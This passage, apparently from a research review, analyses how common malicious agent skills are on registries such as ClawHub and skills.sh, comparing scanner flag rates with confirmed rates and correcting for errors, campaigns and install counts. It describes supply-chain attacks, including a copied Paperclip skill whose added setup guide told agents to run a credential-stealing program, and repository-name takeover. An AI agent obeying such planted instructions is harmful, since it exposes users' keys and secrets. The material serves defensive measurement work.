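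The definition of a suspicious case is also surprisingly narrow. It covers only the 15 cases in which the skill matched the repository's code, the repository looked suspicious and the repository was not a security tool. A harmful skill in an unrelated but innocent-looking repository would not count, although the check seems designed to find poor matches. The combined score was below 40 out of 100 in 121 cases, which the team takes as a sign of a weak connection to the repository or an immature project. Adding all of these to the 15 would raise the share to at most 4.7%. Many are probably harmless, since a developer may keep unrelated skills in one repository, but the check did not establish that.

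To control costs, the team gave the model at most 200 lines from SKILL.md and the README, plus up to 100 lines each from as many as three other files. An attack beyond those limits would not have affected the score.

Two researchers also reviewed a random sample of 20 flagged repositories. Two were no longer available, and both reviewers judged the other 18 to be benign. This supports the view that most of the alerts were false alarms, but the sample is too small to distinguish a malicious rate of 0.52% from one of 10%. Even if 15% of flagged repositories were malicious, a random sample of 18 would contain none about 5% of the time. The two missing repositories could also have been malicious.

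Holzbauer and colleagues do not report a similar review of the 15 suspicious cases, so it is unclear how many were real attacks. Reading 15 repositories would have taken little time and shown whether the check also finds malicious skills, in addition to clearing harmless ones.

An attacker can also make a malicious skill match the repository around it. The malicious presentation skill described earlier differed from the original by only three lines. If an attacker copied a whole project and made a similar change, the documentation and nearly all the code would still match the skill. The copy would probably have a short history and no stars, but so do many legitimate projects. In the sample, 43.4% of the repositories with flagged skills had no stars, and the flagged repositories' metadata looked much like that of randomly chosen repositories. An attacker who took over an abandoned repository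 would inherit its history. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could build a repository that looks benign.

Comparing a skill with the original project would be a better defence against such copies. A reviewer could then look only at the lines that differ, which in the presentation skill were the attack. The method requires finding the original, and it would not help with a skill that an attacker had written from scratch.

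The repository check is still useful for deciding which alerts people should read first. It cost less than one cent per case, or about $24 for the whole sample. At that price, a registry the size of skills.sh in March could spend about $116 to check all 12,004 skills that its own scanners had flagged. The registry should send both poor matches and suspicious repositories to reviewers, and it should not clear a skill automatically just because the project around it looks genuine.

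## Turning flags into a prevalence estimate

Most published rates for agent skills come straight from a scanner, and only a few come from studies in which someone tested what a skill's author intended. The table lists the scanner rates first, then the confirmed rates. It includes one new scan, *SkillsMetric* (2026), which gave 138,133 SKILL.md files a risk score and flagged those above a threshold.

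| Study | Date | Registry | Unit counted | Property | Test of intent | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | December 2025 | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | Distinct skill | Risky pattern | None | 26.1% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (Snyk) | February 2026 | ClawHub | Author and skill ID | Critical issue | None | 13.4% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | March 2026 | ClawHub | Skill | Flag from the registry's scanners | None | 46.8% |
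| Holzbauer and colleagues | March 2026 | skills.sh | Skill | Flag from the registry's scanners | None | 23.0% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | March 2026 | SkillsDirectory | Skill | Flag from the registry's scanner | None | 6.0% |
| *ClawHub Security Signals* | May 2026 | ClawHub | Latest version of a skill | SkillSpector advisory | None | 48.7% |
| *SkillsMetric* | Published August 2026 | SkillMD-138K dataset | SKILL.md file | Score above threshold | None | 1.75% |
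| Liu, Chen and colleagues | January 2026 | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | Listing | Malicious | Test runs, then two reviewers | 0.16% |
| Koi | February 2026 | ClawHub | Skill | Malicious | Analysts' review and campaign links | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (Snyk) | February 2026 | ClawHub, including deleted skills | Author and skill ID | Malicious | Manual confirmation | 1.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | About March 2026 | Seven registries | Distinct skill | Malicious | Two reviewers and an arbiter | 0.27% |
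| *From Instructions to Exploits* | April 2026 | ClawHub | Skill | Malicious | Review of files and test runs | 0.95% |
| Etteib and colleagues | Published June 2026 | ClawHub and others | Skill | Malicious | Two reviewers | 0.10% |

The registries' own scanners flag 6.0% to 46.8% of skills. The three studies that confirmed malicious skills across several registries found them to be 0.10% to 0.27% of skills, and the three confirmed rates for ClawHub alone range from 0.95% to 11.9%.

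### Definition, registry and date

The prevalence estimate depends most on how a flagged skill is defined. In May, ClawHub's automated verdicts were "suspicious" for 37.8% of its skills and "malicious" for 0.3%, so counting suspicious skills gives an estimate about 124 times as high as counting malicious ones.

A scanner's threshold has a similar effect. In a single run, *SkillsMetric* flagged 1.75% of its files at a score of 25 or more, rated 17.6% above its "safe" level, and rated only about 0.3% as high or critical. None of these figures is a malware rate, because inspection showed that the top-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools, and the scan did not read scripts.

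The rate also depends on how broadly "malicious" is defined. Of the 131 skills that Etteib and colleagues confirmed as malicious, 82 hid their purpose, and counting only those would lower the rate from 0.10% to 0.06%. At the other extreme, Pandey and colleagues cite a study by Nöther and colleagues in which most of 473 popular skills had at least one configuration that carried out a malicious action. Nöther and colleagues searched for harmful configurations, so their result does not describe skills as people normally install them.

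Confirmed rates differ between registries even when one team applies the same method to all of them. Wang and colleagues confirmed 230 of 37,858 skills from ClawHub (0.61%), 58 of 9,643 from skills.rest (0.60%) and 7 of 30,789 from skills.sh (0.02%). The highest rate is about 27 times the lowest. Some of this difference could come from which skills the team collected, since its 11,064 skills from skillsmp.com were only about 2% of that site.

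The flag rates of 46.8%, 23.0% and 6.0% are much weaker evidence about registries, because each registry uses different scanners. SkillsDirectory's 6.0%, for example, comes from more than 50 rules, which may be less sensitive than the other scanners.

Koi and Snyk scanned ClawHub within days of each other, so timing cannot explain the gap between Koi's confirmed malicious rate of 11.9% and Snyk's 1.9%. Snyk did not have time to review every skill it flagged. If Snyk's historical copy of ClawHub contained all 341 skills that Koi identified as malicious, and Koi was right about them, at least 8.6% of the skills in that copy were malicious. Some of the gap therefore reflects how much manual review each team did.

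The scan date matters more over the following months because ClawHub removed most of the February malware and grew more than tenfold by the end of March. Both changes would lower the malware rate even if attackers kept uploading at the same pace.

### How one campaign changes the rate

Three of the confirmed counts depend heavily on a single campaign or on one or two publishers. The next table removes those skills from both the malicious count and the total:

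| Study | Published rate | Skills removed | Rate without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koi | 11.9% | 335 from ClawHavoc | 0.24% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 0.95% | 552 from two publishers | 0.11% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 0.16% | 85 from one publisher | 0.07% |

The removal reduces the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest from about 75 to about three. So most of the disagreement among these three studies comes from a few prolific attackers and whether they were active at the time of each snapshot.

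A single publisher may also account for the difference between registries. In the January crawl, 0.19% of skills from skillsmp.com were confirmed malicious, compared with 0.08% from skills.rest. The publisher of the 85 brand impersonations appears to have used skillsmp.com, and without those skills that site's rate is 0.07%.

The lower rates are a better guide to how common other attacks were. They are no more correct than the higher ones, though, because someone browsing ClawHub on 1 February could have come across hundreds of ClawHavoc skills.

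Campaigns also make the usual confidence intervals too narrow. For 157 malicious skills among 98,380, the standard 95% interval is 0.14% to 0.19%. This treats the skills as 157 independent events, but one publisher uploaded 85 of them. Without that publisher, the rate would have been 0.07%, well below the interval.

Snyk's way of counting has the same problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted several versions of a skill as one, but counted a republished copy separately if it had a new ID or author. They attribute more than 40 skills to one party, which could be over half of their 76 confirmed cases.

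Ordinary publishers produce clusters of flagged skills too, because they reuse code and habits. In the December survey, one publisher had 95 of its 132 skills flagged. If each skill were flagged independently at the overall rate of 26.1%, that publisher would have about 34 flagged skills, and rarely more than 45. In the scientific library that Kassis and colleagues maintain, eight skills shared the false alarm about API keys described earlier, which is closer to one repeated mistake than to eight independent ones.

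Statisticians describe this loss of information with an effective sample size. Suppose a sample of n skills includes m from each publisher, and results for skills by the same publisher have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The sample is then worth about as much as this number of independent skills:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 200 skills, ten from each of 20 publishers, with a ρ of 0.3, the result is 200 / 3.7, or 54.

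Test sets need similar care. *SkillScreen* (2026) uses a benchmark that groups malicious skills into 4,575 families by structural similarity. One of its test procedures keeps each family entirely in either the training data or the test data, so a detector can't score well just by recognising near-copies. Repeated tests can also count the same labelling error many times. Yang and colleagues traced 65 apparent scanner misses to only six skills, which their source datasets had wrongly labelled malicious.

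Counting authors instead of skills avoids giving prolific authors extra weight, but it also changes the denominator. Liu, Wang and colleagues flagged 26.1% of skills, yet 2,891 of 4,530 authors (63.8%) had at least one flagged skill. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that poor security habits are widespread, because an author with three skills, the median in their crawl, would have a 60% chance of at least one flag even if flags fell at random. The share also rises for their 87 highest-risk skills, which are 0.3% of skills but came from 1.6% of authors (71).

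### Correcting a flag rate for the scanner's errors

A flag rate includes false alarms and leaves out whatever the scanner missed:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

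The hypothetical scanner described at the start flagged 17 of 100 skills, with 80% recall and 90% specificity. The formula gives 0.07 / 0.70, or 10%, which is the true prevalence in that example.

For the December survey, Liu, Wang and colleagues used a recall of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%:

(0.261 + 0.942 − 1) / (0.825 + 0.942 − 1) = 0.265

The corrected rate, 26.5%, is almost the same as the flag rate because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. False alarms add about 4.3 percentage points to the flag rate, and misses remove about 4.6. The corrected rate is still a rate of risky patterns, not of malware.

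The survey's margins of error are too small. They are roughly what the ordinary formula gives for 200 skills, the size of the whole test set. For precision:

1.96 × √(0.867 × 0.133 / 200) = 0.047

But precision depends only on the 60 skills that the scanner flagged, 52 of them correctly. Recall depends on the 63 vulnerable skills, of which the scanner missed 11. The team says it used the Wilson method, which works better than the ordinary formula for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. For a proportion p among n skills, with z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

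(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With the right denominators, the intervals are about twice as wide as the published ones:

| Measure | Counts | Published | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 52 of 60 | 86.7% ± 4.7 | 76% to 93% |
| Recall | 52 of 63 | 82.5% ± 5.3 | 71% to 90% |
| Specificity | 129 of 137 | 94.2%, no margin given | 89% to 97% |

The same mistake seems to have affected the team's interval for the corrected prevalence, 23.1% to 30.2%. The team's method combines the uncertainty in recall and specificity. It gives about 21% to 31% with denominators of 63 and 137, and nearly the published width with 200 for both. The team's range of 23% to 30% is just the sampling interval, rounded, although the team describes it as accounting for changes in the language model's verdicts between runs and prompts.

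How the team chose the 200 skills may matter as well. It says it deliberately included extra flagged skills. That would make recall look too high and specificity too low, since skills the scanner flagged, rightly or wrongly, are overrepresented. Precision and the share of unflagged skills that are vulnerable (11 of 140) would not be distorted in this way, so they offer another route to prevalence:

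0.261 × 52/60 + 0.739 × 11/140 = 0.284

This estimate of 28.4% is within the wider interval. The team also tried a different adjustment, giving vulnerable skills one weight and harmless skills another, and reports that recall rose from 82.5% to 83.8%. This adjustment cannot change recall, because recall is calculated only from vulnerable skills, which all have the same weight.

The Rogan-Gladen correction can fail completely when the test skills differ from those in the registry. Wang and colleagues measured a recall of 92% and a specificity of 95% for MalSkills, then flagged 0.41% of the skills in their large scan:

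(0.0041 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.92 + 0.95 − 1) = −0.053

A prevalence of minus 5% is impossible. The review of MalSkills' flags showed that it raised far fewer false alarms in the registries than expected from its test results.

### Why rare malware produces mostly false alarms

Suppose a scanner has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. In a collection of 100,000 skills, its precision depends on how many are malicious:

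| Malicious skills | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 4,750 | 50% |
| 200 | 190 | 4,990 | 3.7% |

The last row is closest to the confirmed rates in the large studies. In that row, the scanner still finds 95% of the malware, but more than 96% of its flags are wrong.

Precision on a test set can be misleading when malicious skills are much rarer in the collection being scanned. *Scan Before You Install* reports 96.95% precision, 95.05% recall and a 7.06% false positive rate on one benchmark, which implies that about 70% of the benchmark's cases were unsafe. In a collection of 100,000 skills with 200 malicious ones, a scanner with the same recall and false positive rate would raise about 7,050 false alarms, and its precision would be 2.6%.

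For half the flags to be correct in that collection, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.19%. A small test cannot establish a rate that low. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report no false positives from their critical-level detectors on the 100 most used skills from skills.sh. With 95% confidence, this shows only that the rate is below about 3% for skills of that kind. A 3% rate across the 3,984 skills in their scan would produce about 120 false alarms, more than the 76 malicious skills they confirmed. To show that the rate is below 0.19%, they would need to test about 1,600 randomly chosen harmless skills without a single false alarm.

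Such low rates do seem achievable, since the flags that reviewers rejected in the MalSkills scan were only about 0.15% of the collection.

The Rogan-Gladen estimator is of little use for malware this rare, even with a good test set. In the example with 200 malicious skills, the scanner flags 5.18% of the collection, and the formula correctly gives 0.2%. If the team put the specificity at 94.8% instead of 95.0%, the formula would give a prevalence just below zero.

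A better method is to review the flagged skills and correct only for misses. If reviewers remove every false alarm, the formula becomes the confirmed share divided by recall. For MalSkills, with 400 confirmed skills and a recall of 92%, the corrected total is about 435, a prevalence of 0.29%.

This correction is only as accurate as the recall figure. Wang and colleagues also tested the pipeline released by Liu, Chen and colleagues, which caught 9 of 100 known malicious skills. If its recall in the January crawl was also 9%, the 157 confirmed skills would imply about 1,740 malicious ones, or 1.8% of the snapshot. The test used another language model and different attacks, so 1.8% is not a reliable estimate. But a tenfold error in recall causes a tenfold error in the prevalence estimate, and none of the large studies measured recall on a random sample of the registry's own skills.

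### What a published scan has to report

Readers can interpret a scan's rate, and recalculate it under their own definition, if the report gives:

- the dates, the registries, and how many skills each registry advertised and the crawler retrieved
- the unit behind each percentage (listing, distinct skill, version, repository or publisher), its denominator and the rule for duplicates
- the property counted, with separate totals for malicious, undecided, dual-use and merely risky skills
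- the scanner's version, language model and threshold, and the number of skills it failed to examine
- how many skills it flagged, how many of those people reviewed, and how reviewers settled disagreements
- the counts behind recall and specificity, how the team chose the test skills, and what reviewers found in a random sample of unflagged skills
- the number of publishers and known campaigns behind the confirmed skills, and the rate without the largest one

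## Accounting for installs and for changes after the scan

A prevalence figure gives every skill the same weight, whether ten thousand people installed it or nobody did. It also describes the files as they were on the day of the crawl. To estimate how many users are at risk, researchers also need install counts and a check of whether the files have changed since the crawl.

### Weighting skills by installs

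Suppose a registry lists 10,000 skills with 1,000,000 installs between them. Compare two possible sets of malicious skills:

| Malicious skills | Their installs | Share of skills | Share of installs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 that nobody installed | 0 | 1% | 0% |
| 1 popular skill | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2% |

By the usual measure, the registry with 100 malicious skills is a hundred times worse, yet those skills have harmed nobody. In the other case, one install in 50 is malicious. The last column is the install-weighted rate:

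install-weighted rate = installs of malicious skills / installs of all skills

This is still not the share of users at risk, because people install more than one skill. If 1,000 users install ten skills each and 1% of those 10,000 installs are malicious, from 10 to 100 users could be affected.

Downloads are concentrated enough that weighting skills by them matters. Xiong and Zhang counted 62.3 million downloads across ClawHub's 65,175 listings in June 2026. The most popular 1% of skills had 21.36% of them, or about 20,400 each, while the less popular half averaged about 360. If downloads reflect use, missing one malicious skill in the top 1% would be about as serious as missing 57 in the lower half.

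Malicious skills sometimes become popular. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes one on ClawHub that had 7,743 downloads when a researcher found it on 2 February. Holzbauer and colleagues found that the skills.sh registry's scanners flagged 16.2% of skills with more than 1,000 installs, not much below the 19.3% for all skills.

Only 755 of the 62,219 skills in that comparison had more than 1,000 installs. Reviewers could read all 755, flagged or not, in about 126 hours at ten minutes each. A random sample of 755 skills would include only about nine of these popular ones.

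### What registries count as a download

skills.sh counts an install when someone uses its command-line tool with usage reporting turned on. Ling, Zhong and Huang found that it also records the date it first saw each skill and separate install counts for each kind of agent. The counter misses anyone who turns reporting off or copies the files straight from GitHub. It can also count one user many times. A company that tests its software on a fresh machine 50 times a day, and installs a skill each time, could add 1,500 installs a month.

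ClawHub keeps a running total of downloads for each skill. Xiong and Zhang treat these totals as a measure of attention rather than use. They left ClawHub's separate install counts out of their analysis because those counts are too low.

The download totals probably include a lot of automatic traffic. The median listing had 515 downloads, but 77.86% of listings had neither a star nor a comment. Hundreds of people are unlikely to have chosen the typical skill out of 65,175. Mirrors, security scanners and research crawlers download skills in bulk, and each full pass could add one download to every listing. If so, real use is more concentrated than the figures above suggest.

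### The skill family with 1.7 million installs

In August 2026, the security company Zenity reported a family of malicious skills on skills.sh with more than 1.7 million installs. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* calls these "downloads" in its headline, but the article explains that they do not represent unique users. Zenity's original report, *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, gives enough detail to work out roughly what the number means.

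On 2 July, an attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under the publisher name getpaperclipai instead of the real paperclipai. The skills in the copy were harmless at first:

| Date | State of the skill files | Installs shown on skills.sh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 July | Unchanged copies of the real skills | 2,264 for one skill |
| 11 July | Attacker adds a malicious setup guide | 46,600 for six skills, on the 24-hour trending list |
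| 1 August | Still malicious | More than 1.7 million for the family |

The setup guide told agents to download and run a program that collected login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets.

Zenity's figure of 1.7 million installs is the sum of the counters for all six skills in the family, and Zenity says it does not know how many separate users were affected. The number is probably far below 1.7 million, judging by the individual counters. On 11 July, the leading skill had 7,800 installs, and the six together had almost exactly six times as many. Later, several skills each showed nearly 300,000, about a sixth of the final total. The most likely explanation is that people or programs usually installed the whole set and skills.sh counted each skill separately. The 1.7 million would then represent about 300,000 installations of the set, some of which could be repeats or automated. One skill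 had 2,264 installs three days after the attacker created the repository, which is suspiciously fast for an unknown publisher.

The number of victims should be lower still. Anyone who installed the skills before 11 July got clean files, and stayed safe if they never updated them. These early installs are probably only a small part of the total, since at 7,800 installs a day each skill would have had about 47,000 between 5 and 11 July. A later install was harmful only if the agent then ran the attacker's code, for example by following the setup guide. Zenity advises treating a computer as compromised if that code ran, and otherwise treating an install as a reason to investigate.

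### How a correct verdict goes out of date

A scanner that cleared the Paperclip copies on 5 July would have been right, but its result would have been out of date six days later. Ordinary authors also make changes quickly. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the histories of 84,200 skills on GitHub and found that 83.1% of successive changes to a skill came within a week of each other.

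The team kept only skills with more than three recorded changes, and 58.5% of these had fewer than five changes after their creation, so the 83.1% figure is not the share of skills that change every week. But a recently edited skill is likely to change again soon, so it makes sense to rescan those skills first. The others still need occasional checks, because an attacker can alter a skill that nobody has touched for months.

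A verdict should specify the exact version it covers. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that, of the marketplaces it compared, only ClawHub provided version information. For an indexed skill, a scan can record a hash of the whole folder or the repository's Git commit ID.

Even an unchanged folder can become dangerous if the skill loads something from a link. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' risk category for this includes scripts, configuration files and instructions that a skill fetches while it runs. The backup script described at the start, which downloads a compression program, belongs in this category. Whoever controls the download address can replace the program without altering any file in the skill, so the folder's hash stays the same. A scan can save a copy of what each link returned, but that copy shows only what was there at the time.

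Someone else can also take over a repository's address. When a GitHub user renames their account, GitHub redirects links from the old name. If another person then registers the old name and creates a repository with the same name as the original, those links lead to the new repository. GitHub blocks this only for repositories that had reached a certain number of downloads. skills.sh and SkillsDirectory are exposed because their install tools fetch skills from GitHub, while ClawHub is much less exposed because it distributes the files itself.

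To find repositories that an attacker could take over, Holzbauer and colleagues registered abandoned account names and checked whether GitHub would accept the old repository names. They found seven such repositories, with 121 listed skills pointing to them (77 on skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory). The team kept the account names so that nobody else could use them.

The median number of downloads was 25, and the most popular skill had 2,032. These figures come from skills.sh and cover at most the 77 skills listed there. Most of the affected skills evidently had few users, but the count of 121 is a minimum because the team had to register accounts by hand and tested only repositories with at least five stars. A scanner that reads skill files cannot find this weakness, because it is in the link.

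### What remains after a removal

Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the Paperclip copies within 12 hours of Zenity's report. This stopped new installs from those pages, but people who already had the skills still had to delete them. Zenity warns that copies may remain in other repositories and catalogues.

The security company AIR has since counted such copies. It investigated TrojanPony, a campaign that began in July 2026 and used fake "improved" versions of popular coding skills to install a password stealer on Windows. The attacker's original GitHub account no longer existed by 26 November, but on that day AIR still found the malware kit in 487 public repositories. *IT之家's 速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the breakdown:

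| Type of repository | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Forks of the malicious skills | 413 |
| Repositories linked to a fake PC version of the game GTA VI | 51 |
| Real developers' repositories that the attacker had broken into | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop apps | 3 |

Forks stay online when the original repository disappears. The 487 repositories include 413 skill forks and 74 repositories from the other three groups, so the total is not a count of malicious skills. It does not measure victims either, because bots may have made many of the forks. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), 50 bots forked the fake game, which would account for nearly all of the 51 repositories in that group. Bots may also have made some of the 413 skill forks. AIR's researchers suspect that someone inflated the stars on five of the malicious repositories, which had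 2,482 between them, so a scan that drops unpopular repositories could keep these.

GitHub's search leaves out most forks, as noted earlier, so a crawl that relied on it would probably have missed many of the 413.

A registry can also keep showing a skill's scan results after the files have been removed. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that skills.sh still listed one of the fake skills on 29 November, with passes from three scanners. The listing pointed to the deleted account, so its install command may no longer have worked, but anyone who already had the skill and looked it up would still have seen the three passes.

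Other campaigns spread across several registries from the start. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes more than 800 malicious repositories that posed as skills or MCP servers (programs that give agents extra tools). They were listed more than 600 times in public registries and catalogues, so removal from one site could leave listings on others. Island also reports 14 million downloads, but that figure covers the whole operation of about 7,600 repositories, most of which did not pose as skills or MCP servers.

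*From Registry to Repository* (2026) found 3,709 links between skills on skills.sh and copies that people kept in their own repositories. People often adapted these copies to their projects, and added text more often than they removed it. If one of the originals turned out to be malicious, a search for its hash would miss every edited copy, even if the harmful lines were still there.

Older software registries have the same problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Guo, Xu and colleagues, which found that over 72% of malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, remained on mirror servers after they were discovered.

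### What repeated scans would measure

The collections are also growing so fast that old results soon describe only a small part of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues crawled 98,380 skills in January 2026, and when they refreshed the crawl later that year, they found about 1.24 million, 12.6 times as many. The January skills made up at most about 8% of the new total.

Repeating a scan can show how a registry changes if each skill keeps a stable identifier. Xiong and Zhang crawled ClawHub on 22 June and 14 July, and matched listings by internal ID instead of name. The total rose by 2,921, from 65,175 to 68,096, but 1,601 of the June listings had disappeared, so about 4,500 others must have appeared. They did not establish why listings disappeared, which a study of malware would need to do.

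With dated verdicts for each version, researchers could also measure how often clean skills turn malicious and how long malicious versions stay available. These durations affect prevalence. If the number of malicious skills is roughly steady:

malicious skills present = new malicious skills per day × average days each stays up

Suppose attackers upload ten malicious skills a day and each stays up for 22 days, about as long as the malicious Paperclip skills did. A scan would find about 220 of them. If the registry instead removed each skill after two days, a scan would find about 20, although attackers would be uploading just as many.

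The interval between scans matters for the same reason. A scan on 5 July would have found the Paperclip copies clean, and a scan on 5 August would have found them gone. With a random starting date, monthly scans have about a 73% chance (22 / 30) of catching a skill that is malicious for 22 days. Weekly scans would catch it at least three times. Saving the install counter at each scan would also show how many installs happened while the skill was malicious, which is more useful than the lifetime total.

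Version histories can fill the gaps between scans if the repository still exists. Huang and colleagues used them to run two scanners on skills before and after 876 changes that were meant to improve security:

| Scanner | Fewer serious findings | No change | More serious findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco | 133 (15.2%) | 633 (72.3%) | 110 (12.5%) |
| Snyk | 95 (10.8%) | 717 (81.8%) | 64 (7.3%) |

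The team concludes that such changes rarely reduce the risk that scanners can detect. But a skill with no serious findings before a change could not have had fewer afterwards, so the table may understate how effective the changes were. The scanners may also have missed real improvements. A change in the number of alerts is therefore weak evidence that a skill has become safer or more dangerous, and someone still has to read the changed lines.

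Scanners change over time too, as VirusTotal's falling flag rate on ClawHub suggests. To separate changes in the scanner from changes in the skills, a repeat study should run the same scanner version on the old and new files. Researchers need to keep the old files themselves, because the registry may not. Xiong and Zhang lost access to the public archive of ClawHub's skills between March and June, and could compare later listings with the archived files only because they had their own copy from 20 March.
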